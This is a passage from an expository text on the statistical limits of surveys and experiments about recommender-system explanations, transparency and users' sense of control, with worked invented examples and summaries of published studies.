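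The software fits the model by searching for the values that bring the model's predicted covariances as close as possible to those in the data. The predictions follow from the arrows, so if clarity affects control at 0.6, control affects performance at 0.6, and nothing else connects them, the predicted correlation between clarity and performance is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36.

Finally, the researcher judges the result with the fit statistics used for questionnaires, such as CFI and RMSEA. In this example, all 24 degrees of freedom are used to test whether the items belong to the right constructs. The paths between the constructs go untested, because three paths can reproduce any three correlations. A CFI of 0.98 would suggest that the items are grouped correctly, but it would not be evidence that clarity affects control.

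### Why reversed arrows can fit equally well

Suppose the three constructs correlate like this after the model has corrected for noise:

- clarity and performance: 0.50
- performance and control: 0.60
- clarity and control: 0.50

In one model, clarity improves performance, perhaps because people who understand the app use it better, and both clarity and performance affect control. The path from clarity to performance is 0.50, from performance to control 0.47, and directly from clarity to control 0.27. The researcher could instead reverse the arrow between clarity and performance, supposing that good recommendations make the app seem clearer. The three numbers stay the same, and both models reproduce the correlations perfectly.

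The models predict different effects from making the app clearer. In the model where clarity improves performance, raising clarity by one standard deviation raises control by 0.27 directly and by another 0.50 × 0.47 through performance, for a total of 0.50. If performance affects clarity instead, the total is only 0.27. If control affects clarity and performance rather than the other way round, making the app clearer has no effect on control, and that model can also fit perfectly.

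Models that predict the same correlations are statistically equivalent. Li and Singh give an example from a survey of 1,203 students in introductory physics courses. In their model, students' belief that others see them as a physics person affects their confidence in their ability and their interest in the subject, and confidence also affects interest. But each of these three links could instead run the other way or be only a correlation, and Li and Singh count 27 versions with exactly the same fit (CFI 0.998, RMSEA 0.060).

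Earlier studies had chosen other versions that started with confidence or interest. Li and Singh based theirs partly on interviews with 70 students. Some of the students said that instructors had called their questions "easy" or "trivial", and that this hurt their confidence and then their interest. Interviews can make one direction more plausible, though people may be wrong about what influenced them.

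*Causality on Cross-Sectional Data* gives a general rule for diagrams, proved by Verma and Pearl in 1990. The 2015 paper states that two diagrams are equivalent if and only if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same "v-structures". A v-structure is a place where two arrows meet at one variable and nothing directly connects the variables they come from. These three diagrams have no v-structure, so they are equivalent:

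- clarity → performance → control
- clarity ← performance ← control
- clarity ← performance → control

The diagrams clarity → performance → control, control → performance → clarity, and clarity ← performance → control all predict that clarity and control will be unrelated among people who give the same performance rating. The diagram clarity → performance ← control has a v-structure, meaning that both arrows point into performance, and it predicts that clarity and control will be unrelated in the whole sample. A survey can therefore count against some diagrams, though usually several remain.

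Researchers can at least report alternative models. *Towards Restorative Urban Spaces* (2026), a study of nature videos on public screens, compared five models. They fell into two groups, and the models within each group fit the data identically. The paper concluded that fit "does not identify path direction or causal mediation".

### Performance as a cause, an effect or a confounder

Hooimeijer's finding about performance is compatible with at least three diagrams. In each of them, every arrow has a strength of 0.6.

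If clarity and performance each cause a sense of control, people feel more in control when the app explains how it works and also when it works well, but clarity and performance don't affect each other.

Perceived performance could be an effect of clarity, by way of control. Viewers who understand the app would feel more in charge of it and therefore think it does a better job.

If performance is a confounder, a good feed makes the app seem clear and makes viewers feel in control, but clarity itself doesn't increase their sense of control.

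| | Performance as a cause | Performance as an effect | Performance as a confounder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of performance and control | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correlation of clarity and control | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Correlation of clarity and performance | 0 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| What rises if a notice makes the app clearer | Clarity and control | All three | Clarity only |
| What rises if the recommendations improve | Performance and control | Performance only | All three |

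Performance and control correlate at 0.60 in every diagram, so that correlation alone can't show which diagram is right. The other two correlations can help. For instance, perceived accuracy correlated with all four transparency factors in the survey by Hellmann and colleagues, which is hard to reconcile with a diagram in which clarity and performance are unrelated.

The correlations differ this clearly only because each diagram omits one of the three possible links. If all three are included, which is usually more realistic, every version fits perfectly. Even without the third link, the diagram with performance as a confounder fits exactly as well as one in which clarity improves performance and performance increases control. A notice would make people feel more in control under the second diagram but not the first, so a company deciding whether to add one could reach opposite conclusions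 from two models with the same fit.

### A significant correlation without a causal link

The confounder may also be something the researcher never asked about. Suppose general satisfaction with a platform has a standardized effect of 0.6 on people's ratings of transparency and 0.6 on their ratings of agency, and nothing else connects the two. The ratings will correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A habit of agreeing with statements, one source of common method variance, could also make the ratings correlate.

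With 149 people, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.36 runs from about 0.21 to 0.49. If the true correlation were zero, fewer than one in 100,000 surveys of this size would produce one this strong by chance. The result is therefore highly significant and correct as an estimate of the association. But a significance test only addresses whether chance could explain the correlation, and here satisfaction explains it.

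A larger survey would only make the estimate of the same correlation more precise. With 3,000 people, the interval would narrow to about 0.33 to 0.39, but the causal effect would still be zero.

Comparing equally satisfied people would remove the correlation only if the survey measured satisfaction perfectly. If 30% of the variation in satisfaction scores is noise, adjusting for those scores leaves a correlation of about 0.14. This would probably not be statistically significant in a survey of 149 people, but it would be highly significant in a survey of 3,000. A researcher could then wrongly report that transparency affects agency "even after controlling for satisfaction".

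### Three larger surveys

Three recent surveys bear on whether people who know about a platform, or feel informed about it, are more willing to act against harmful content. None measured how well people catch faults. In the table, the adjusted coefficient is the change in willingness that goes with a one-point rise in knowledge or transparency, after adjusting for the other variables in each analysis.

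| | Chung | Xie and colleagues | Zhu and Song |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 348 Americans aged 18 to 25 | 3,000 internet users in China | 500 Weibo users in China |
| Date | May 2025 | March 2021 | March 2022 |
| Supposed cause | Knowledge of social media algorithms | Perceived transparency of the reporting system | Perceived transparency of the reporting system |
| Outcome | Intention to act against misinformation | Willingness to report harmful comments | Willingness to report harmful comments |
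| Correlation | −0.23 | 0.545 | 0.601 |
| Adjusted coefficient | −0.172 | 0.379 | 0.265 |

Chung (2025), in *When knowing more means doing less*, found that young adults who scored higher on awareness and knowledge of algorithms were less inclined to take "corrective action" against misinformation. This meant warning others in a comment, sharing counter-information, pointing out flaws or reporting it to the platform. People with higher scores also thought social media content was less reliable. Chung suggests that they may have become cynical and stopped believing their actions make a difference, but the survey didn't measure cynicism.

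How often people use social media may also explain part of the result. Heavy users scored lower on knowledge and were more inclined to take corrective action, which would produce a negative correlation between the two even if knowledge had no effect. Chung's *Statistical analysis appendix* (2025) reports a regression that controls for social media use, age, education and other characteristics. The coefficient for knowledge is −0.172, with a 95% interval from about −0.33 to −0.01. The size of the standard errors suggests that the coefficient is in scale points, in which case the correlation by itself would imply a coefficient of about −0.36. The controls would then have removed about half of the association, and an unmeasured confounder might account for the rest.

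Chung also asked whether people intend to seek out views different from their own. Her structural equation model supports the interpretation that people who know more about algorithms think their feeds are narrow, and so make less effort to find other perspectives. The published correlations fit this explanation closely. Knowledge correlates at −0.20 with perceiving diverse views in one's feed, which correlates at 0.40 with seeking them out. The product of these two correlations is −0.08, which equals the correlation between knowledge and seeking out diverse views.

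But the same numbers fit equally well if a varied feed affects both knowledge and seeking, or if the whole chain runs in reverse. People who look for other views could plausibly end up with more varied feeds. Chung's full model includes more variables, corrects for noise and fits well (CFI 0.977, RMSEA 0.052), but it doesn't show which way the causation runs. Chung says that the coefficients are correlational and that the analyses were exploratory and not preregistered.

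The two Chinese surveys suggest the opposite. In *Antecedents of Reporting Harmful Comments*, Xie, Song and Bai (2025) asked people how much information platforms give about their decisions on user reports, and how willing they were to report harmful comments. Someone who rates transparency one point higher on the seven-point scale is about 0.38 points more willing to report. The coefficient, 0.379, comes from a model with interactions, so strictly it applies to someone who scores zero on several other scales, which is impossible. The estimate is still usable because it is also about 0.38 at average scores.

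The paper says in its discussion that transparency "promotes" this kind of participation, but its limitations section correctly says that the correlations "cannot be understood as causality". Apart from the other attitudes in the model, the analysis controlled for gender, age, education and social media use, but not for how often people had reported comments before. Past reporting could influence both answers, since people who have used a reporting system know more about how it works and are probably more willing to use it again.

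Zhu and Song (2025), in *Users’ perception of media content and content moderation*, asked about past reporting. It correlated with both perceived transparency (0.387) and willingness to report (0.485), as a confounder would. After they controlled for it and several other variables, perceived transparency still predicted willingness to report, with a coefficient of 0.265, as did the perceived fairness of the reporting system, with a coefficient of 0.211.

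That makes a better case for an effect of transparency, but transparency and fairness correlate at 0.783, or about 0.85 after correction for noise, so people may barely distinguish the two. A single general opinion of the reporting system could produce all three correlations between transparency, fairness and willingness to report, if its paths to them were 0.91, 0.86 and 0.66 respectively. In that model, neither transparency nor fairness affects willingness. Three paths can often be made to match three correlations, so the match shows only that the survey can't rule out a general opinion as the cause.

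Zhu and Song's results for "perceived human agency" raise a similar problem. The term refers to the belief that people rather than AI make and apply the rules for handling reports, not to a user's feeling of directing what she sees. This belief correlated at 0.283 with willingness to report, but its coefficient fell to −0.005 once the analysis included transparency, fairness and the other variables. Zhu and Song suggest that human involvement makes the system seem fairer and more transparent, which then encourages reporting. If so, transparency and fairness are mediators. But people who already think well of the system may also assume that humans run it, in which case the original correlation was due to confounding. Adjusting for either a mediator or a confounder can shrink a coefficient, so the fall to near zero can't show which explanation is right.

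The American and Chinese results may differ mainly because the surveys measured different things, rather than because of the countries. The American results concern knowledge of how a feed selects content, while the Chinese results concern how informed people felt about what happens to a report. Knowing a lot about algorithms could itself make someone doubt that complaining will help. In the Chinese surveys, people rated the reporting system and then said whether they would use it, so a good opinion of the system could raise both answers.

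All three surveys also measured intentions. *Social bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) describes five preregistered experiments that instead counted the reports people made. Participants reported only about half of the abusive comments, and their reports showed bias between social groups. A survey about willingness would miss this bias, because few people would say, or even know, that they are less willing to report abuse against some groups.

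In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) randomly assigned 2,936 Americans to one of 54 designs for reporting a post and then asked how transparent the process seemed. An experiment like this can show that a design makes reporting seem more transparent, but not whether people who find the process more transparent go on to report more posts.

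### Sampling, preregistration and sensitivity analysis

A more representative sample makes it more likely that a correlation holds beyond the people surveyed. Xie and colleagues used quotas to match their respondents to the population of Chinese internet users. More than 80% of Zhu and Song's respondents had a bachelor's degree, so their results may not apply to less educated users.

Poor sampling can also create a correlation. Suppose 400 people try the invented app. Of the 200 who find it clear, 100 feel in control, and so do 100 of the 200 who find it unclear, so clarity and control are unrelated. The 100 who find the app unclear and don't feel in control then stop using it. Among the 300 who stay, only half of those who find the app clear feel in control, compared with all of those who find it unclear. In a survey of current users, clarity would appear to reduce control. Including former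 users would fix this, but satisfaction and past experience influence ratings even in a representative sample.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before seeing the data. It protects against trying many outcomes, controls and models and then reporting only the ones that worked. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated pairs of scales at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one significant result if the tests are independent. But a preregistered model can still have its causal arrows the wrong way round, and following the plan would then confirm the wrong model. Preregistration is more useful for inferring cause if the researcher also lists the rival causal diagrams in advance and says which correlations would count against each.

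Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. To produce the whole correlation of 0.545 in the survey by Xie and colleagues, a confounder's effects on perceived transparency and willingness to report would have to multiply to 0.545, as they would if each were about 0.74. Researchers can compare this with the variables they measured. For example, the perceived influence of harmful comments correlated at 0.372 with transparency and at 0.517 with willingness. The product is 0.19, so a confounder of that strength would explain only about a third of the correlation.

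This makes it less likely that one ordinary background variable explains the whole association. But a general opinion of the reporting system could be a much stronger confounder, because both scales are about that system. In Zhu and Song's data, an opinion with paths of 0.91 and 0.66 would be enough to do so. Sensitivity analysis shows how strong a confounder would have to be, but other evidence is needed to establish whether one that strong exists.

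The calculation also assumes that any error comes from a confounder. If people come to see the system as transparent because they already use it to report comments, causation runs in the opposite direction, and the calculation can't account for that, however strong a confounder it assumes. Surveying the same people repeatedly could show whether their perception of transparency or their use of the system tends to change first.

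## Experiments that vary the explanation

Randomly assigning who sees an explanation rules out reverse causation, because viewers of the hypothetical video app can't have received a notice as a result of already feeling in control. But random assignment doesn't show whether an effect came from what the notice told viewers or from the mere fact that the company had bothered to write one.

The result is also an average, so a notice that helps half the viewers and confuses the other half can appear to have no effect. And participants often see the notice for only a few minutes.

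### What the control group sees

Suppose the real notice reads "This clip is first mainly because you finish most cooking clips." Researchers could compare it with any of four controls:

| Control | Example | What a comparison with the real notice shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No text | A blank space | The effect of the whole notice, including the mere presence of text |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | "This clip lasts two minutes and comes from a kitchen in Lisbon." | The effect of offering a reason, when both groups have the same amount to read |
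| Empty explanation | "This clip is first because our algorithm chose it for you." | The effect of the information in the reason |
| False explanation | "This clip is first because you often comment on cooking clips", shown to someone who never comments | The effect of the reason being true |

Researchers call the empty kind "placebic", after the placebo pill. The choice of control can change the conclusion, as these invented results show:

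| Group | Feeling of control (1 to 7) | Correct predictions of the ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No text | 3.6 | 50% |
| Irrelevant text | 3.7 | 50% |
| Empty explanation | 4.2 | 50% |
| False explanation | 4.5 | 42% |
| Real explanation | 4.5 | 68% |

Compared with no text, the real notice raises the feeling of control by 0.9 points. The empty explanation achieves 0.6 of that, and the false one achieves all of it. Only the prediction test separates the real notice from the others. People shown the real notice score 18 percentage points higher than those shown no text and 26 higher than those shown the false explanation, but 8 of those 26 points arise because the false explanation makes predictions worse. A false explanation is therefore a good control for testing whether people can be misled, but using it to measure how much a true explanation helps overstates the benefit.

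The idea of an empty explanation comes from an experiment at a library photocopier, published in 1978. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask people at the machine if they could go first. When the person asking had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, and 94% agreed if the person was in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing.

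*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested how empty explanations affect trust in a meal recommender. Thirty people with a background in IT used an app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch despite her dislike. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw informative ones, for instance about how the app used her details to calculate calories.

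| People out of 10 who | No text | Empty | Informative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Even in groups of ten, a difference between 2 and 9 is unlikely to be due to chance, though a difference between 0 and 4 could be. The study can't show that the empty and informative explanations worked equally well, because only large differences are detectable in groups this small.

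The empty explanations also gave people a reason to choose the salad. Both versions included the claim that people would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four people who chose the salad after seeing empty explanations said they wanted the best result for the mother. The informative explanations described calculations that never took place, because the app was a mock-up with fixed recommendations. The experiment therefore varied how informative the explanations seemed, but didn't test whether their truth mattered.

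In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a larger test that measured what people learned. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for different people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group saw only the answer, one also saw an empty explanation ("Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual"), and one also saw a useful explanation, such as that people with long lifespans should claim later to increase their monthly payments. All three groups then did ten new cases without help.

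The average error was 2.87 years for people who saw no explanations during practice, 3.05 for those who saw empty ones and 2.52 for those who saw useful ones. People who saw useful explanations clearly did better than those who saw empty ones (p = .0025), but their advantage over people who saw none could have been chance (p = .073). They did earn larger bonuses for accuracy than both other groups. Part of the gap between useful and empty explanations may exist because the empty ones hurt performance by taking up reading time in a practice session limited to seven and a half minutes, a possibility readers can see because the study included both controls.

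People were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were useful or empty. However, those who saw empty explanations weren't significantly more satisfied with the practice session than those who saw none, so empty explanations don't always increase satisfaction.

A newer study from outside media, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), tested explanations in a mock version of a recommender that the Dutch police use, through two representative survey experiments. In the first, with 717 people, the explanations covered the procedure, the rationale for the recommendation, or both. The second, with 1,005 people, tested specific instructions for getting the service a person wanted. Explanations in any form increased trust, and in the first experiment they also made people more likely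 to follow the recommendation.

Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may trust a recommendation more when they see the government making an effort to explain it, whatever the explanation contains. The results fit that idea, but they also fit the simpler possibility that each kind of explanation told people something useful. Testing an explanation with no useful information would help decide between the two. If it raised trust as much as the others, effort would be the better explanation for the results.

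Explanations raise trust in some studies but not in others. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists eight papers in which explanations increased trust compared with no explanation or a random one, and six that couldn't confirm this effect. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found higher trust with visual, rule-based and verbal explanations, but no matching rise in how well people thought they could understand and predict the system. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, adding an explanation to the most accurate system lowered trust.

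Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) had two models judge forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without written explanations. The explanations raised the models' confidence ratings but not their accuracy, and a placebic control linked the higher ratings to the presence of text rather than its content. This is a useful pilot for a human study, but a model's confidence rating isn't evidence that a person would feel reassured.

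### Correct and distorted explanations

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations with different levels of correctness, including some that were partly correct. They showed 200 people a series of curves and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each. The simulated AI chose class A if a certain stretch of the curve contained a peak and class B if it contained a valley. Random wiggles of similar size made that stretch hard to find, so a coloured highlight marked where to look.

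For one group, the highlight covered the right stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be correct about half the time.

| Overlap with the right stretch | People | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
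| 100% | 51 | 69.0% |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% |

Reducing overlap from 100% to 70% clearly made people's predictions less accurate. Reducing it further to 55% made little difference, probably because accuracy was already close to guessing. The effect of the smallest distortion, from 100% to 85% overlap, is unclear because the data are compatible with both a loss of almost 15 percentage points and no loss.

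People learned unevenly, which the averages don't show. With correct highlights, some participants predicted very well while others stayed near 50%. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than three quarters right. Many people therefore learned nothing from a perfectly correct explanation, and distorting the highlights mostly reduced the number who worked out the rule. Some people predicted accurately but described the wrong rule when asked what the AI had used.

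Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their own accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. If that also holds for feeds, a questionnaire would be least informative when a platform's explanations are wrong, which is when a regulator most needs the information. But the result comes from an exploratory analysis of an artificial task. A shifted highlight also differs from a label that gives one true reason and omits three others, so the percentages can't be used to set a standard for recommendation labels.

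People sometimes react against poor explanations. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. In both studies, people could compare the explanation with a song or picture they could judge for themselves. A viewer can also check a claim about her comments this way, but not a claim about how much weight the app gives to freshness.

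### Whether people read it

*f-RecX* (Al-Hazwani, Morgenshtern et al., 2025) reports that one in three explanations in recommender interfaces went unread, and puts the best length at about 20 words.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found by accident that many participants did not read the AI's explanations carefully. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final decision. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling people to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed this one. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

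The hidden check probably makes it look as if people read less than they did. It appeared in the easiest case, where the AI's suggestion matched everyone's first choice, and people generally spent about 46% less time on matching suggestions. Someone could also have read the instruction but refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. Spillner and colleagues thought they had hidden the check too well.

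Participants weren't careless about the task either. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it. Reading the explanations may not have contributed to this increase, because someone who always followed the AI would have been right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%. Accuracy can therefore improve in an experiment even if few participants take in what the researchers varied.

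Low readership also weakens the effects that researchers can measure. Suppose offering a notice raises the feeling of control by 0.2 points on average, and only a third of viewers read it. If an unread notice has no effect:

effect on readers = effect of offering the notice / share who read it = 0.2 / (1/3) = 0.6

A study needs about nine times as many people to detect an effect of 0.2 points as reliably as one of 0.6. The formula also assumes that a notice affects only the viewers who read it, which research on empty explanations makes doubtful. If a notice reassures people merely by being there, 0.6 is too high.

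Analysing only the people who pass a manipulation check can bring back the confounding that random assignment removed. Viewers who read notices may be more patient or more interested in the app, and if the control group sees no text, researchers can't tell which of its members would have read a notice. Comparing readers with the whole control group would then mix the effect of the explanation with these differences. Researchers can report the result for everyone first, then use the check to interpret it. If the control group sees an empty explanation, they can ask both groups the same question about what the text said, though different kinds of people may still read each text.

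### Who learns from an explanation

*Is explanation the cure?* (Wang, 2026) reports a dissertation experiment that compared two news recommenders, one with no explanation and one with a joint text explanation, which covered both the particular recommendation and how the system works in general. In Wang's earlier eye-tracking experiment with an entertainment recommender, joint explanations produced better understanding than either part alone.

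In the news experiment, the explanation improved both perceived and objective understanding on average, but mostly among people with high AI competence, which Wang defines by knowledge, skills and attitudes towards AI. People with low competence generally showed no comparable improvement. Trust in the system and attitudes towards it improved in some cases among the more competent, and barely changed among the others. The University of Amsterdam has embargoed the chapter on this experiment in *Is explanation the cure?* until May 2028. The dissertation's concluding chapter gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

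The control group saw no explanation, so the gain in perceived understanding could partly be a placebo effect. The gain in objective understanding is more convincing, because a text with no real information might reassure people but wouldn't help them answer questions about how the system works.

The experiment randomly assigned who saw the explanation, but it could not randomly assign AI competence. It can therefore show that explanations work better for people with high competence, but not that competence is the reason. Wang found that competence is correlated with age, education and socioeconomic status, so the result might arise because more educated people are more used to reading such texts. In that case, teaching people about AI would help them less than the result suggests.

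Claims that an explanation helps one group more than another also need large samples. In an invented study with 100 people in each of four groups, scores on a test of understanding have a standard deviation of 25 points:

| | No explanation | Explanation | Gain | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High competence | 55 | 70 | 15 | ±7 |
| Low competence | 45 | 50 | 5 | ±7 |
| Difference between the gains | | | 10 | ±10 |

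The first gain is clear. The low-competence group's gain could be chance, but the evidence that the two gains differ is only borderline, so this group may have learned something too. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the gains differ, so researchers have to test the difference itself.

If Wang's pattern holds on real platforms, a rule like Article 27 could mainly help users who already understood the most. In the invented study, the explanation widens the gap between the two groups from 10 points to 20.

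### Why persuasion is not agency

Companies have an interest in explanations that get people to accept recommendations. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, tested whether explanations have this effect in a preregistered experiment with 759 Americans. Participants marked films they had seen, and a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote explanations for recommendations of new films. One group saw recommendations without explanations, one saw generic explanations that described only the recommended film, and one saw "contextualized" explanations that linked the recommended film to films the person had watched.

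| Average rating from 1 to 7 | None | Generic | Contextualized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency, trust and ability to give feedback | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

The generic explanations were about as long as the contextualized ones, so they are a better control than no explanation. The difference between the two suggests that the references to people's own films mattered, not just the extra text. In simple tests on all 2,740 ratings, generic explanations also made people less willing to watch than no explanation did. That drop was no longer significant in a regression that accounted for each person giving several ratings, while the benefit of contextualized explanations remained.

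The researchers kept only 759 of the 1,401 people who completed the survey. They removed some for failing a check before random assignment, which does not bias the comparison between groups. But they also removed people who, after assignment, failed a second check, answered too fast or admitted answering at random. If a dull explanation makes people rush, it also makes them more likely to be removed, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

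The contextualized explanations were also closer to advertising than to an account of the ranking. The model had instructions to highlight how the film "directly appeals to the provided viewing history". Such an explanation could make someone more willing to watch the film even if the system had picked it for another reason.

Agency requires that people can act on their own goals, which may mean turning a recommendation down. Suppose an app recommends ten films, and a viewer would enjoy five of them:

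| Text she sees | Enjoyable films chosen | Other films chosen | Total chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Sales pitch | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Informative explanation | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The sales pitch more than doubles the number of films she chooses, but she won't like four of them. The informative explanation doesn't change how many she chooses, but it helps her choose better. In a study that measured only willingness to watch, the sales pitch would score higher. One man Feng and colleagues interviewed said that the films didn't interest him and that he felt he understood they weren't for him. His low willingness to watch lowers the explanation's average score, though the explanation may have done exactly what he needed.

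Researchers could measure whether an explanation helps people choose films by having them rate how much they expect to like each one, letting them watch some, and asking them to rate those again. A good explanation brings the two ratings closer together. Better choices wouldn't establish that people have effective control over the recommender, though, because people can choose well from a list without being able to change what it contains.

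*Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) reports an earlier online experiment in which participants were asked more directly about control. It tested several ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed algorithm. All of them made participants more aware of how the feed worked and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less helpful for judging whether the feed's output was correct or its behaviour sensible and consistent, which people would need to judge to notice a fault.

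Feeling in control is different from being able to judge whether one has control. If an app has no working settings, an honest explanation should lower viewers' perceived agency, because they learn how little they can do. A researcher who expects every good explanation to raise perceived agency would count this as a failure.

### Keeping people from guessing the hypothesis

Participants who guess what a study is about may give the answers they think the researchers want. The purpose is easy to guess when a notice about transparency is followed by questions about transparency. Giving the control group an empty explanation helps, because both groups then see a notice and have similar reason to make the same guess. Showing each person only one version also helps, because someone who rates the app both with and without a notice can see what changed.

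Participants can guess the hypothesis from the questions. Eiband and colleagues asked everyone, including the ten people whose app had no explanations, whether "the explanations within the app" had made the algorithm more understandable. If those ten answered the questions in the order the paper describes them, they learned that something was missing just before they rated their trust. Feng and colleagues asked whether "the text helps me to trust the recommendation", which suggests to participants that the text has an effect. "I trust this recommendation" would be more neutral and would also make sense to a group without an explanation.

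Researchers can also mix these questions with others about speed or layout, and leave manipulation checks until after the main outcomes, because a question about the notice draws attention to it. At the end, they can ask participants what they thought the study was testing. Removing those who guessed correctly would cause the same problem as removing non-readers, so it is better to report results with and without them.

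Performance tests are harder to distort than ratings. A viewer who wants to please the researchers can rate her sense of control a 6 instead of a 4, but she can't correctly predict how the app will rank new clips unless she has learned something about the ranking.

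## Experiments that separate explanation from control

An app update can add explanations and settings at the same time. In the invented video app, an update might add a notice beside each clip and sliders for freshness and sport. If the company gives the whole update to a random half of its viewers and they feel more in charge than the other half, the update caused the difference. But the experiment can't show whether the notice or the sliders were responsible.

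In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested a redesigned news recommender that both showed people the political and topical interests it had inferred from their behaviour and let them adjust its recommendations. The redesign made people more aware of filter bubbles, in which a system keeps presenting content that fits what they already believe. Most people got less extreme news, though some moved the system further towards an extreme.

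Seeing the inferred interests could by itself have raised awareness. Even the news might have changed without the settings. Someone who discovers that the system has classed her as a conservative may start clicking on other articles, and a recommender that learns from clicks will then change what it shows her.

In the video app, suppose viewers rate their agency at 3.8 out of 7 with the old version and 5.1 with the new one. Very different results for the separate parts would be compatible with that rise:

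| What might be true | Explanation alone | Settings alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the explanation matters | 5.1 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| Only the settings matter | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Each contributes half | 4.45 | 4.45 | 5.1 |
| Neither works without the other | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 |

### The 2 × 2 design

To tell these apart, researchers need to test the two middle columns. In a 2 × 2 design, chance decides whether each viewer gets the explanation and, separately, whether she gets the settings. That creates four groups, whose average agency ratings might be:

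| | No settings | Settings | Effect of settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Explanation | 3.9 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Effect of explanation | 0.1 | 0.6 | |

The effect of one feature at a fixed level of the other is a simple effect. The explanation has a simple effect of 3.9 − 3.8 = 0.1 without settings and 5.1 − 4.5 = 0.6 with them. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

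interaction = (5.1 − 4.5) − (3.9 − 3.8) = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

So the explanation raises perceived agency only slightly for viewers who can't act on it, and much more for those who can. If real results looked like this, requiring a platform to explain its ranking would barely raise perceived agency when the platform offered no options.

The whole update raises agency by 1.3 points: 0.1 from the explanation alone, 0.7 from the settings alone and another 0.5 from combining them. The explanation therefore adds 0.1 points if the company introduces it before the settings, and 0.6 if the settings are already there. The average, 0.35, doesn't match its effect in either case, so it makes little sense to attribute a fixed share of the 1.3 to the explanation.

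An interaction also depends on the rating scale. If 5.1 were close to the highest rating people give, the scale could hide part of the benefit of having both features. An uneven scale could also create an interaction, but to explain this one, the step from 3.8 to 3.9 would have to represent as much additional agency as the step from 4.5 to 5.1, which is hard to believe.

The two features are harder to separate than they appear in the table. The explanation should have the same wording with and without settings, so it can't include "change this under Settings", which would be false for half the people who read it. Viewers who get settings but no explanation still learn from a slider labelled "fresher clips" that freshness affects the ranking. Researchers can measure how much viewers learn from the slider alone by asking all four groups to predict the ranking.

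Some controls need no explanation. Monge Roffarello and De Luca found that people felt more agency when they had to start each TikTok video themselves than when videos played automatically. Pressing play has an immediate and obvious result, whereas a freshness slider changes the mix of clips over hours or days, so a viewer may not be able to tell whether it did anything.

Storms, Alvarado and Monteiro-Krebs (2022) came to a similar view in *‘Transparency is Meant for Control’ and Vice Versa*. They ran workshops in which people designed features for news recommenders, then asked people about mock-ups. Transparency without control left people frustrated, and without some basic transparency they were unsure what the controls did. This is a reason to expect transparency and control to interact, and it suggests that the interaction should be larger for controls whose effects are hard to see. The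 study was qualitative, so it doesn't estimate the size of the interaction.

### How many people an interaction needs

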